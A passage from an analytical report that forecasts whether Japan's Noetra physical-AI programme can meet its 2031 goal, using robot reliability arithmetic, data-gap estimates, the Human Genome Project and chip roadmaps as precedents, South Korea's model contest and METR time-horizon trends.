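Each additional nine of per-step reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, cuts failures to a tenth and lets the robot take on jobs about ten times as long. To reach the 75% pass mark in the strong version of the 2030 question, a robot doing twenty-step jobs must succeed at each step about 98.6% of the time.

This arithmetic is too pessimistic for a robot that detects its mistakes. If it can retry each failed step once, with the same 95% chance of success, only one step in 400 fails both times and the whole job succeeds 95% of the time. But retrying doesn't help if the robot has broken the cup, and a robot that failed to detect a transparent glass once will probably fail again.

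Models do worse on longer tasks in practice. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports how a vision-language-action model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi performed in simulated kitchens. The model completed 80.2% of single-step tasks, 57.1% of multi-step tasks it had trained on and 32.1% of new multi-step tasks. Length can't explain the whole drop, because the last two figures are both for multi-step tasks. Unfamiliar combinations of steps seem to cause much of it.

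The best results come from Generalist, a robotics company that announced its GEN-1 model in April 2026. It reports an average success rate of 99% on several complete tasks, such as folding boxes, compared with 64% for its previous model. One robot packed blocks 1,800 times in a row, and another run produced 86 folded T-shirts without a failure. When there are no failures in n attempts, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n, which is about 0.2% for the blocks and 3.5% for the T-shirts. Both limits are too low if the company picked its best runs. Generalist also says that some tasks would need even higher success rates to be useful.

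Cutting a robot's failure rate to a tenth can require a lot more data. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained a simulated arm to put a peg into a hole and found that failures fell as a power law, so each doubling of the demonstrations cut the failure rate by a fixed proportion. Their figures imply that cutting failures to a tenth takes about 25 times as many demonstrations with a clearance of 10 mm, and about 180,000 times as many with 4 mm. The second figure goes far beyond anything the team tested, and mainly shows that more demonstrations alone won't be enough. Adding a wrist camera or using better demonstrations also let the system work to finer tolerances.

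A forecaster reading a progress report should check whether "success" refers to a step, a task or a whole job. If Noetra's partners publish success rates in 2029 only for short tasks, long tasks probably aren't working yet.

### A hundred thousand years of data

Developers of language models found most of their text on the web. A robot model needs video paired with the motor commands that produced each movement, and the web has almost none. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the size of this shortage in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025). He started from a calculation that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data of a large vision-language model. The largest comparable robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had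 collected in under a year. At that rate, collecting an equivalent amount of robot data would take about 100,000 years.

The estimate assumes a constant pace of collection, but the pace changed within months. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, reported 270,000 hours of recordings, or 31 years, growing by over 10,000 hours a week. It declared that robotics was no longer limited by data. At 10,000 hours a week, the wait falls to about 1,700 years. By April 2026 the company had over half a million hours. If that total doubled every year, it would reach Goldberg's figure in early 2037.

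The estimate also assumes that robots need as much data as chatbots. GEN-1 is good evidence against this, since it needed only about an hour of robot data for each task. Its earlier training used no robot data, only recordings of people wearing cheap sensors. But Generalist chose the tasks and trained for them, while under the strong version of the 2030 question, the software can't be changed once the testers have chosen the workplaces.

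People also produce demonstrations much faster than remote-controlled robots do. In an experiment described in *HubEgo-100K* (2026), people produced 1,400 demonstrations an hour, compared with 135 using a robot. Training on two hours of robot data and one hour of human data produced a score of 128 points, compared with 74 for three hours of robot data. Ordinary internet video is less useful because exact finger movements are very difficult to recover from a flat picture, even though YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video by Goldberg's count.

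Several teams have now measured how much human video helps. *HumanScale* (2026) found that the error in predicted movements fell by about the same amount with every doubling of the data, from 100 to 5,000 hours. In *UniWAM* (2026), adding human video helped only once there were about 1,000 hours of training data. *EgoStudy* (2026) warns that most such studies measure prediction error and leave open whether robots then act better. *EgoScale* (2026), which used over 20,000 hours, provides some evidence that they do, as it found a strong correlation between prediction error and the performance of real robots.

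The largest of these tests is Dyna-2. According to *ZEGO* (2026), increasing its human video from 1,000 to 1,000,000 hours raised average performance on 14 physical tasks from 20% to 53%, or 11 percentage points for each tenfold increase. If the trend continued, reaching 75% would take 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years of video. Better methods could greatly reduce this amount, but planners who rely on them should say so.

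Xiaomi's results are more encouraging. The company collected over 100,000 hours of recordings from people using handheld grippers, and used about 20,000 of those hours to test the effect of more data. Its robots then tried four household tasks in unfamiliar rooms with unfamiliar objects. They succeeded 26% of the time without the recordings, 53% with an eighth of the 20,000 hours and 75% with all of them. The last doubling added only six points. The 75% success rate equals the pass mark of the strong question, although the robots had trained on all four tasks.

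A late starter like Noetra may not have to record all its training data itself. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on about 38,100 hours of public robot data and human video, with no privately collected data.

Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots that are already earning money. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. At that rate of collection, 20,000 robots working day and night could gather 100,000 years of data in five years. Deploying that many robots is possible, but their work would have to be varied, and building a robot good enough to sell 20,000 units for varied work would already require solving most of the problem. Goldberg sensibly suggests starting with narrow jobs and expanding to similar ones, which is also his company's business.

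Data can cause smaller delays too. At the time of a review described in METI's *GENIAC to Further Support Generative AI Development in Japan* (2025), one company was collecting video more slowly than planned, and another had chosen Japanese text and code so noisy that training on them kept lowering its model's scores. Both found ways to continue. For Noetra, the figure to check is the amount of physical data. Its launch statement gives the number of GPUs it will have but not the hours of recordings. METI wants datasets on friction and touch. If nobody has published their size by the interim evaluation in fiscal 2028, a shortage of data is probably delaying the project.

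### What simulators get wrong

Simulators can generate years of practice quickly, and South Korea is counting on them. Herald Business reports that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, repeated the 100,000-year figure while promising a general-purpose foundation model for physical AI within three years. He wants to fill the gap with real-world data and synthetic data from purpose-built simulations.

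According to Goldberg, simulation already works well for flying and walking robots but is unreliable for handling objects. A cup stays in a robot's grip if friction can support its weight, and friction depends on how hard the fingers squeeze and how slippery the surface is. Suppose two fingers each press with a force of 5 newtons on a cup that weighs 4.4 newtons. If the friction coefficient is 0.5, they can support 5 newtons and the cup stays up. If the glaze is damp and the coefficient is 0.4, they can support only 4 newtons and the cup falls. A robot trained in a simulator that sets the coefficient slightly too high can therefore learn a grip that drops the cup.

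Soft materials are difficult because they change shape wherever something touches them, and the new shape changes the contact. Tea is also difficult because it moves as the cup tilts, which shifts the weight. People's Daily's *物理人工智能，加速走进现实世界* (2026) lists complex contact, soft deformation, fluids and uneven ground as things that simulators still can't model precisely in real time. Uneven ground is a surprising entry, given Goldberg's praise for simulated walking, but a robot can often recover from a slightly wrong step, which it can't do after dropping a glass.

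Errors in how Noetra's model represents physics will matter before 2031, because NEDO's interim goal requires the 2029 model to generate synthetic data for other companies. If the model gets friction wrong, robots trained on that data will learn the mistake. The best test is to train a robot with and without the synthetic data and compare the results on real objects. A developer that reports only simulated results has left out this comparison.

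### Nine months with the new computers

Necessary steps multiply in a plan just as they do in a robot's job. Noetra's computing centre should open in June 2028, about nine months before its multimodal model is due. Suppose the chances, all invented, are as follows:

- The building, power and cooling are ready on time: 80%.
- The GPUs arrive on time: 90%.
- The training data are ready: 80%.
- Noetra trains the model successfully in the time left: 80%.

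If the four steps are independent, the chance that all of them happen is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 46%. The plan is therefore more likely to fail than to succeed, even though each step is likely on its own.

Independence is a strong assumption. Without it, the four figures only show that the chance of all four steps succeeding is between 30% and 80%. The upper limit is the chance of the least likely step. The lower limit applies if the four kinds of failure never happen together, because their chances then add up to 70%. Shared causes usually push the answer towards the top of the range, because a good manager makes every step more likely and a national shortage of electricians can delay several things at once. Some connections lower the answer instead. For example, if the builders skip tests to open on time, the computers may be less reliable during training.

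A backup also helps. Noetra will start on other providers' computers, so a late centre wouldn't necessarily stop it. If those computers had a 50% chance of being enough, the chance of success would rise from 46% to 55%.

The start of construction, planned for April 2027, will be the earliest sign of whether the project is on schedule. The plan allows 14 months for building. If work starts three months late and still takes 14 months, only six months will be left for training on the new machines.

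### Choosing a method too early

A five-year project has to choose a method at the start, and another may overtake it before the project ends. Switching methods then means retraining staff, collecting different data and admitting that some of the money was wasted. ICOT's commitment to logic programming is the classic case.

Researchers still disagree about the best way to build physical AI. In People's Daily, Ma Xiaojian of a Beijing AI institute describes three approaches: training on large collections of recordings, practising in a simulated copy of the real world, and having a language model write programs that control the robot. He expects them to merge gradually and advises governments not to back only one. Robot models also have different starting points. Most vision-language-action models are built on models that understand text and pictures, while "world-action models" are built on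 models that generate video. Noetra's first phase is a language model, which will have contributed less than planned if video turns out to be the better starting point.

Japan has taken the risk of lock-in seriously. AIST's exploratory research runs in parallel with Noetra's work, and Noetra plans generative models as well as reasoning ones. NEDO is also paying up to 2.8 billion yen for outside advice until March 2028. In the terms for that work, *マルチモーダル基盤モデル開発にかかる国内外の最新技術動向及び開発成果最大化のための調査*, NEDO assumes that the model's architecture will need revision and asks for alternative scenarios. The Sakai centre's GPUs can train many kinds of model, so they tie Noetra to one method much less than ICOT's specialised machines did ICOT. Lock-in is therefore a smaller danger here than in the 1980s. It would be a bad sign if AIST kept publishing promising ideas and none of them appeared in Noetra's models.

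### Why planners choose early dates

People are often too optimistic about their own work, even when they have nothing to gain. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked university students when they would finish their theses. The students estimated 34 days on average but took 56. Even their average estimate for if everything went as badly as possible was only 49 days. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had thought most likely.

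Other experiments by the same team suggest why. People planned by imagining how the task would go and paid little attention to how similar tasks had gone. Their predictions became more realistic when the researchers made them connect past experience with the present task. People were also less optimistic about other people's work than their own. An outside forecaster has the same advantage over Noetra's managers, though she knows less about the project.

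A thesis is a small project, and students don't get funding by promising an early date. Ministries and laboratories do compete for money, so they have a reason to promise more than they believe. Flyvbjerg, the planning researcher, calls this strategic misrepresentation and considers it a major cause of failure in large projects. But even honest bids can lead to a date that is too early. Suppose five laboratories give sincere estimates ranging from 2030 to 2038, and the ministry funds the one that says 2030. It has probably chosen the laboratory that most underestimated the time needed.

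Noetra's deadline of March 2031 comes from NEDO's basic plan, which set it in March 2026, about three months before Noetra won the contract. The programme's funding also ends in March 2031, so the date probably reflects the budget more than any bidder's optimism. South Korea's minister has a political reason for his three-year timeline. He called those years a "golden time" to become the leading power in physical AI, which is an argument for spending money now.

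### Budgets, borrowed engineers and safety approval

Yearly budgets add a funding risk to the technical ones. Noetra's first contract ends in March 2028, about two months before the computing centre is due to open. NEDO will therefore have to decide on further funding before Noetra can show what it can do with the new machines. Frequent reviews can also favour work that shows results within six months, and a dataset on friction may take longer.

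Noetra built its research organisation around staff from its core members, its investors, AIST and Preferred Networks, and many of its engineers are on loan. Borrowing engineers is a quick way to assemble a team, and ICOT's borrowed engineers did good work. But the employers of Noetra's engineers may want them back, and some of those employers build rival models. In Noetra's launch statement, NEC's chief executive describes his company as one of the few in Japan that can develop foundation models from scratch. IDC (2026) sees a related danger in reconciling the wishes of 44 investing companies, and suggests looking at what Noetra chose *not* to build in its first model. Warning signs would include a growing list of features for particular shareholders and the departure of several team leaders in one year.

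Safety approval matters mainly for the strong version of the 2030 question, since Noetra can release a model without certifying any robot. The outline of the national robot strategy that NEDO published says only that the government will consider a safety certification scheme. The strategy starts with eight fairly simple kinds of work, such as inspection, transport and cleaning, and leaves harder ones until about 2030 or later. Britain expects its full law on self-driving cars to take nine years from the start of the legal review. Japan may not need anything so elaborate, because factories already use robots under existing rules. But if there is no draft standard for AI-controlled robots by about 2028, few employers will let such robots work beside their staff by early 2031.

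### How a missed goal becomes a met one

A plan can fall behind without missing a date if officials change the goal. Most obviously, they can announce a new target before the old one is due. They can also narrow the conditions, for example by testing a robot in one prepared room when it was supposed to work anywhere. Or they can count activity instead of results. Japan, for example, could have counted its subsidised trials of self-driving vehicles as driverless services.

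Small changes of wording can have the same effect. In its evaluation scenario, METI worded its 80% adoption target in two ways. On one slide, a firm counts if it works with synthetic data that Noetra's model *generated*, and on the next, if it works with synthetic data that the model *organised*. The difference is probably a mistake, but the second wording could include firms whose data came from a foreign simulator.

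NEDO's yearly reviews make some changes routine, and the agency has asked its outside adviser to propose new targets where needed. Many revisions will be reasonable, such as replacing a benchmark that has become too easy. A change is suspicious if it makes a goal easier after the project team has seen its results.

The main text of NEDO's basic plan ends with a list of revisions, starting with the plan's adoption in March 2026. A forecaster can compare each later version with the original, especially the verbs.

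## Checking whether a plan is built to keep its dates

The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read human DNA by 2005, and its managers announced in April 2003 that they had finished. Chip makers followed a shared timetable for about two decades and often ran ahead of it. A reader can check whether Noetra's plan has the features that made progress predictable in those two cases.

### The Human Genome Project

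The American government planned to spend about $3 billion over 15 years to sequence the human genome. The genome has roughly 3 billion bases, the chemical letters of DNA, and in 1990 it cost several dollars to read one. At $5 each, the sequencing alone would have cost $15 billion, so the planners first set out to bring the price down to 50 cents per base. That target let everyone check progress long before the deadline. By late 2002 the price was below 9 cents.

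The project also had milestones that tested parts of the job. Its first plan called for a map of 600 to 1,500 genetic landmarks by 1995, and researchers had about 3,000 by September 1994. They practised on smaller genomes, finishing yeast in 1996 and a roundworm in 1998. A finished sequence could have at most one error in 10,000 bases. A team at Stanford University, which had done some of the sequencing itself, later rechecked samples and found that most of the work beat this standard.

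Managers replaced the five-year goals in 1993 and again in 1998. The second revision brought the final date forward to 2003, partly because a private company, Celera, had said it would sequence the genome within three years.

Even this success depends on what counts as a complete genome. The 2003 sequence covered about 99% of the regions that contain genes, but only about 92% of the whole genome. Most of the rest was repetitive DNA that the methods of the time couldn't piece together, and researchers didn't finish it until 2022. If the goal was a literally complete genome, it was met 17 years late. It seems fairer to count the goal as met, since the managers had adopted the narrower standard before they finished.

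### The chip makers' roadmap

The American semiconductor industry published its first national roadmap in 1992, and industry associations from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined later in the decade. Their experts looked about 15 years ahead and rewrote the whole document every two years. For each year, they listed what the machines in a chip factory would have to achieve. They coloured an entry white if manufacturers already had a solution, yellow if they knew of one, and red if nobody knew of one.

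The roadmap's dates for the size of a chip's features tended to be too cautious. The 1994 edition gave 2004 as the date for 130-nanometre chips, the 1997 edition moved the date to 2003, and Intel was selling them in 2001. Sharing a date can help an industry meet it. An equipment maker that expects all its customers to want a new machine in 2003 has a good reason to build one, and the customers can then plan their factories around it.

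The roadmap did much worse where the usual methods stopped working. The 2001 edition forecast that processors would run at over 11 gigahertz by 2010, but heat kept them at around 4. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints finer patterns, reached mass production about a decade later than the industry had hoped in early editions. The industry published the last edition in 2016, when only a few companies could still afford to make the most advanced chips.

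Both plans started from a method that already worked and aimed to make it cheaper or smaller. Their progress could also be measured by adding up units of work, because reading the second billion bases is much like reading the first. Getting a robot to clear tables in one kitchen isn't a fifth of the work of getting it to do so in five, and nobody yet knows which method will make it work in the other four. Noetra's first model only has to match existing open models, so comparing it with the genome project is reasonable, but its 2031 model is closer to the 11-gigahertz processor.

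### Six things to check

These two cases and the earlier failures suggest a short checklist. It comes from a few programmes whose results we already know, so it is better for finding weaknesses than for calculating a probability.

One check is whether the plan **fixes its measure of success in advance**. The genome project did this with its limit of one error in 10,000 bases. The Fifth Generation project also had clear measures, for translation and Go, but missed them. A fixed measure helps a forecaster see a failure, even if it does nothing to keep the project on schedule. Managers can evade this check by picking an easy measure, or by keeping a measure's name while changing what it means. Chip makers, for example, still sell "7-nanometre" chips, although the number no longer describes the size of any particular part.

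One check is whether someone outside the programme judges its progress. California's regulator publishes how often Waymo's cars stop for remote help, a figure Waymo had little reason to advertise. By contrast, the people who praised ICOT in the 1990s often had ties to it. A programme can get round this check by choosing friendly judges, or by letting independent judges see only what the developer supplies.

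**A plan built to keep its dates includes intermediate results that would show failure early.** DARPA's truck was already well short of its planned distance on roads in 1985, two years before the desert test. Nissan delivered its first step, steering within a lane, on time, but this didn't show whether its cars could handle city junctions. An early milestone has to test the hard part of the job, and planners can most easily avoid that test by scheduling the hard part last.

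**Making funding depend on results** can save public money, as the example of NASA's cargo rockets below shows. It fails when officials have no alternative to the team they are funding, because they will then find a reason to keep paying.

**A known technical route** is the item with the best evidence that it helps a project stay on schedule. ICOT reached its speed target, which was mainly an engineering problem, and dropped most of the goals that needed new ideas. In the mid-2000s GAO found that development costs rose by less than 5% on average in weapons programmes that began with mature technology, and by more than 30% in the others. Planners can seem to have a route by presenting a single laboratory demonstration as one. The chip makers' colour coding is a good defence against this, because experts have to mark what nobody knows how to do.

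**Published revisions.** Anyone can trace the 130-nanometre date through the old editions of the chip roadmap. By contrast, Furukawa's later summary of the Fifth Generation project left out the project's target for Go. Officials can appear to satisfy this item by publishing a new goal without showing the old one, or by changing a threshold they never published.

### What stage gates can do

There is little research on whether stage gates work. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, reviewed DARPA and the agencies modelled on it, and noted that there is little systematic evidence on their methods. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know When to Fold 'Em*, had better data on ARPA-E, the American energy agency modelled on DARPA. They found that its managers often changed projects' milestones, budgets and end dates, and that projects with poor ratings were more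 likely to be cut short. So the reviews influenced decisions, but changing milestones was a normal part of the system.

NASA tried a stricter version in 2006, when it hired two companies to develop rockets and spacecraft that could supply the International Space Station. It paid them fixed sums for completing agreed milestones. One, Rocketplane Kistler, failed to raise the private money it had promised, and NASA ended the agreement in 2007 after paying about $32 million of a possible $207 million. The other, SpaceX, succeeded, and NASA later estimated that its rocket would have cost several times as much to develop under a traditional contract. But paying by milestone controlled spending much better than it kept the project on schedule. SpaceX first reached the station in May 2012, instead of September 2009 as originally planned.

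Frequent reviews can also discourage risky work. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure, with similar scientists on ordinary government grants. The institute's scientists published far more highly cited papers, and also more flops. METI's half-yearly gates are closer to the stricter government grants, which could be a problem for a project that still has to find its method.

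### South Korea's model contest

In June 2025 South Korea's science ministry launched a contest to develop a national foundation model. The target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. Five teams started, and the ministry planned to narrow them to two. The contest is evidence about gates, the checkpoints that decide which teams continue, but not about robots, because the models are mainly language models.

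The ministry changed the rules at the first gate, in January 2026. It had planned to drop one team, but dropped two and decided to recruit another (Asia Business Daily). One of the two, Naver Cloud, had good enough benchmark scores but failed the independence requirement, under which a team must have developed its model itself (Digital Today). Naver, Kakao and KT, three of the country's biggest technology companies, chose not to compete for the open place, which went to a start-up, Motif Technologies.

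For the second round, the ministry added a test by members of the public and gave more points to independence and usability. The results, announced in August, were close:

| Part of the evaluation | Points available | Average score | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4 |
| Experts | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5 |

These figures come from 안 (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*. They show why the official weights can mislead. Benchmarks were worth the most points, but the teams' scores differed more on the user tests, so the user tests could have more effect on who was eliminated.

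Motif was eliminated even though its model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an outside benchmark, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG AI Research, all of which advanced. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, reports Motif's complaint that the scoring formula shrank its 16-point lead over LG to about four. That part of the complaint is weak because the index was worth 25 points, and 16 out of 100 is the same as 4 out of 25. Motif had a better case when it asked why the experts disagreed so much with the benchmark. The ministry dismissed the objection in September and put off explaining why, according to ZDNet Korea.

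The decision is hard to reconcile with the original target. Motif's 47 points would reach 95% of the best model's score only if that model scored no more than 49.5. For Upstage's 37, the limit is 39. By this measure, the gate removed the team closest to the goal. The ministry responds that it also wants models people will use, and Motif did less well on usability. Benchmarks also have problems. 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"*, describes claims that an American data company had offered contestants ways to raise their scores. Artificial Analysis found no sign of systematic memorisation, but it can see only a model's answers, not its training.

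The third round began in September 2026. In early October the ministry was still discussing the criteria with the three remaining teams, so the teams had started work before they knew how it would be judged. Kim Jang-hyun of Sungkyunkwan University had asked for specific targets and milestones beforehand, so that companies could prepare and accept the result (서 (2026), in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*). The ministry first planned the evaluation for the end of 2026 and now expects to finish it in mid-February 2027.

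The aim has changed as well. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, now wants to bring the models closer to the open-weight models used around the world, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). A separate programme, with 4.7 trillion won of public money, is to pursue frontier models from early 2027. South Korea has shown that a ministry can eliminate strong teams, including one led by a national champion, but it has not kept to its original target or schedule.

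### Targets that change every year

The Korean vice minister responsible, Ryu Je-myung, has a serious defence. He told reporters that the ministry had described the contest as a "moving target" from the start, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, had changed the scale of the competition (ZDNet Korea). A government that ignored this and spent two years perfecting an obsolete model would waste money. Noetra's managers face the same problem over five years, and NEDO's yearly review of targets is a sensible response.

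A programme that is free to change its target can always meet it. Ryu's argument is also weaker than it looks, because the target of 95% of the leading models' performance already rose whenever those models improved, so it needed no revision to stay relevant. Faster progress abroad made the target harder to reach, which is a good reason to spend more or admit a miss, but not to count meeting a lower goal as the same success. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, made a similar point, noting that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the contest began.

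The best approach is to let officials revise the target, but keep the original on record and score results against both. For example, in February 2027 the Korean ministry could publish each finalist's score as a percentage of the score of the world's best model and of the best open-weight model. If the figures were 70% and 90% (invented numbers), readers would see that the country had missed its original goal and come fairly close to its revised one, and could decide which mattered more.

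For Noetra, this means keeping the wording of March 2026 and every benchmark level that the committees set. When the committees replace a test, they should run the old and new tests on the same model for at least a year. Statisticians do something similar when they update the basket of goods in a price index, so that they can compare figures from before and after the change. If the old test is saturated, the committees can report that and retire it. The extra testing would cost very little compared with training the model.

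A forecaster should use the target's original wording for the main question and can write a separate question for each revised target. If the main question changes, a probability given in 2026 and a result announced in 2031 may refer to different targets.

### Japan's plan against the checklist

| Item | Japan's plan | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Measure fixed in advance | No published threshold for capability | No |
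| Outside judge | Outside experts at the gates, relying partly on Noetra's reports | Partly |
| Early signs of failure | A model every year, but physical properties only in the final goal | Partly |
| Money that depends on results | Yearly decisions on whether to continue, with one team | Yes, on paper |
| Known technical route | For the first model, but not for physical understanding | Partly |
| Published revisions | A revision list for the plan, but unpublished benchmark levels | Partly |

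The missing measure weakens most of the other items. Outside experts can't say that a model has failed if nobody has defined failure, and officials would find it hard to withhold money because it had.

The experts' independence is also limited, because METI intends to collect the benchmark results for fiscal 2026 and 2028 from the developer's reports and interviews at the reviews. The experts may well run their own tests, since NEDO makes the performance of the released models part of the yearly evaluation, but it would be better to require these tests in writing.

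The main obstacle to spotting failure early is that only the final goal, set for March 2031, covers physical properties. Noetra could pass every earlier gate without showing that its model can reason about friction or weight. Without waiting for NEDO, Japanese laboratories could run PhysBench on each yearly release and publish the scores, which would show by about 2028 whether physical reasoning was improving.

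Japan's control over the money is weaker than it looks, because NEDO would have no model at all if it dropped Noetra. South Korea, by contrast, could drop Motif and still have three teams, and NASA replaced Rocketplane Kistler with another company within months. NEDO's experts are therefore more likely to change the targets or trim the budget than to stop the project, unless the results are terrible.

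NEDO could fix several of these weaknesses before the first model is due in March 2027. It could publish the benchmark level that the selection committee was supposed to set for fiscal 2026, and add a test of physical reasoning to the 2029 goal. It could also ask Noetra to colour-code its technical plan as the chip makers did, showing which parts of the 2031 model are still red.

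## Comparing the date with trends, expert surveys and forecasting platforms

Even a well-built plan can aim at something nobody yet knows how to make. A forecaster can judge the date by extending measured trends, reading surveys of AI researchers, and following people who publish dated predictions and later check their accuracy. The evidence below is mostly about whether *anyone* will have capable robots by 2031, and none of it is about Noetra.

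### Extending a curve to 2031

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can do. It times skilled people on software tasks that take between one second and 16 hours, then gives the same tasks to the model. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) revised the set of tasks and found a similar long-run doubling time of 196 days.

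An employer would want better than even odds, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. On 8 May 2026 it gave 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. NEDO's deadline of 31 March 2031 is 1,788 days after that. At 196 days per doubling, the calculation is

1,788 / 196 ≈ 9.1 doublings

3.1 hours × 2^9.1 ≈ 1,700 hours

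or about ten months of full-time work. The result depends enormously on the doubling time:

| Assumed growth | Increase by March 2031 | 80% horizon on software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | About 80,000 times | About 240,000 hours, or 120 working years |
| Doubling every 196 days | About 560 times | About 1,700 hours, or ten working months |
| Doubling every year | About 30 times | About 90 hours, or two working weeks |

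The top row has some support. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the revised test, puts recent growth at ten times a year, but predicts a slowdown once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable share of developers' computing. An error in the starting point matters much less than an error in the growth rate. If Mythos's true horizon were half the reported figure, each result would arrive one doubling later, which is about six months in the middle row.

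The seven-month doubling trend has recently underestimated progress. In mid-2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of about 100 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes. The trend predicted an 80% horizon of a little over an hour by the following spring, but Mythos reached three hours.

Benchmark scores are harder to extrapolate because most have a ceiling. The best score on Physics-IQ rose from about 30 to about 60 in less than a year and a half. A straight line through those two points passes 100 in 2028, but a curve that flattens could stay below 100 for decades, and two points aren't enough to tell which is right.

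### Driving has improved more slowly than code

Noetra's goal concerns the physical world, so a trend in software is of limited use. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used published results to estimate time horizons for other kinds of work. On science questions, maths contests and programming, models had horizons of 50 to over 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. On tasks that required operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast.

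The horizon grew most slowly in driving. METR took Tesla owners' records of how far their cars went between disengagements, when the driver took over, and converted distance into time. The horizon doubled about every 20 months, a rate that would increase it about eightfold between May 2026 and March 2031, compared with 560-fold for software at 196 days per doubling. METR points out that the driving data are weak because owners may use the system mainly where they trust it, and Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla.

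For robots that handle objects, METR collected results from RLBench, a set of tasks for a simulated arm, but gave no growth rate. Anyone who extends a robot curve to 2031 therefore has to use a growth rate from another field. In its current summary, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all paid work.

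METR's formula shows what borrowing one would mean. If a model's 50% horizon is h and a task takes a person time t, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It averages about 0.6 on METR's software tasks, so each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or 1.8. A model's 80% horizon is then about a fifth of its 50% horizon, and its 75% horizon, the one that matters for the strong version of the 2030 question, is a little over a quarter of it.

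Suppose, as an invented example, that a robot can now do ten-minute jobs in unfamiliar workplaces half the time. By March 2031, it would succeed 75% of the time on jobs of about 20 minutes if it improved at the driving rate, or about 26 hours at the software rate of 196 days. It might just pass the strong test at the driving rate and would pass easily at the software rate, so the result depends almost entirely on whether progress in robotics turns out to be more like progress in driving or in software.

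The method also assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. This assumption fails for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for clips under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Accuracy declined so slowly that METR didn't consider a time horizon meaningful. The assumption may also fail for robots, since picking up a wet glass takes a person two seconds but can be harder for a robot than ten minutes of moving boxes.

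METR expects benchmarks to be easier for AI than real work, partly because developers can run and score them cheaply and so train on similar tasks. Robot trials with real objects, such as cups, are slow and expensive, which is a reason to expect robots to improve more slowly than software.

### What AI researchers expected

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Its results are now mainly of historical interest. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and the same chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close together because an occupation is made up of tasks.

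The survey also covered specific milestones. Researchers expected to wait about 17 years for a robot that could wire a new house, and 27 years for an AI that could solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. No robot can wire a new house yet, but the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved with AI in November 2026, about three years after the survey.

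An earlier survey, from 2016, asked when robots would be able to do some simpler physical tasks. The median answers gave a 50% chance that a robot could fold laundry as well as a person within 5.5 years, and that one could assemble any LEGO set or beat a human in a 5 km race within ten years. These estimates are for when a task becomes "feasible", meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to, so a product for shops or warehouses would take longer.

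Asking for a probability instead of a date also changed the answers. In 2016, researchers who were asked when there would be an even chance of human-level AI gave a median of 40 years, while others who were asked how likely it was within 40 years gave a median of 30%. But across ten of the narrower tasks, Levermore (2023) found that asking for a probability produced later forecasts for five, the same forecasts for three and earlier forecasts for two. A survey date for robots should therefore come with the exact question, and ideally with answers to both forms of it.

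### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a robot will fold a shirt by December, her score is

- (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it does
- (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and random guessing averages about 0.33.

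Levermore scored the 2016 survey in early 2023, when researchers' forecasts for the first five and a half years had come due. The forecasts scored 0.21 over 32 tasks, where lower is better. By his estimate, the researchers expected AI to have achieved about nine of the tasks by then, and it had achieved ten. Making every forecast 1.5 times as far away would have raised the score to about 0.27, and making every forecast 1.5 times as close would have raised it to 0.29. Shuffling the dates among the tasks gave 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first.

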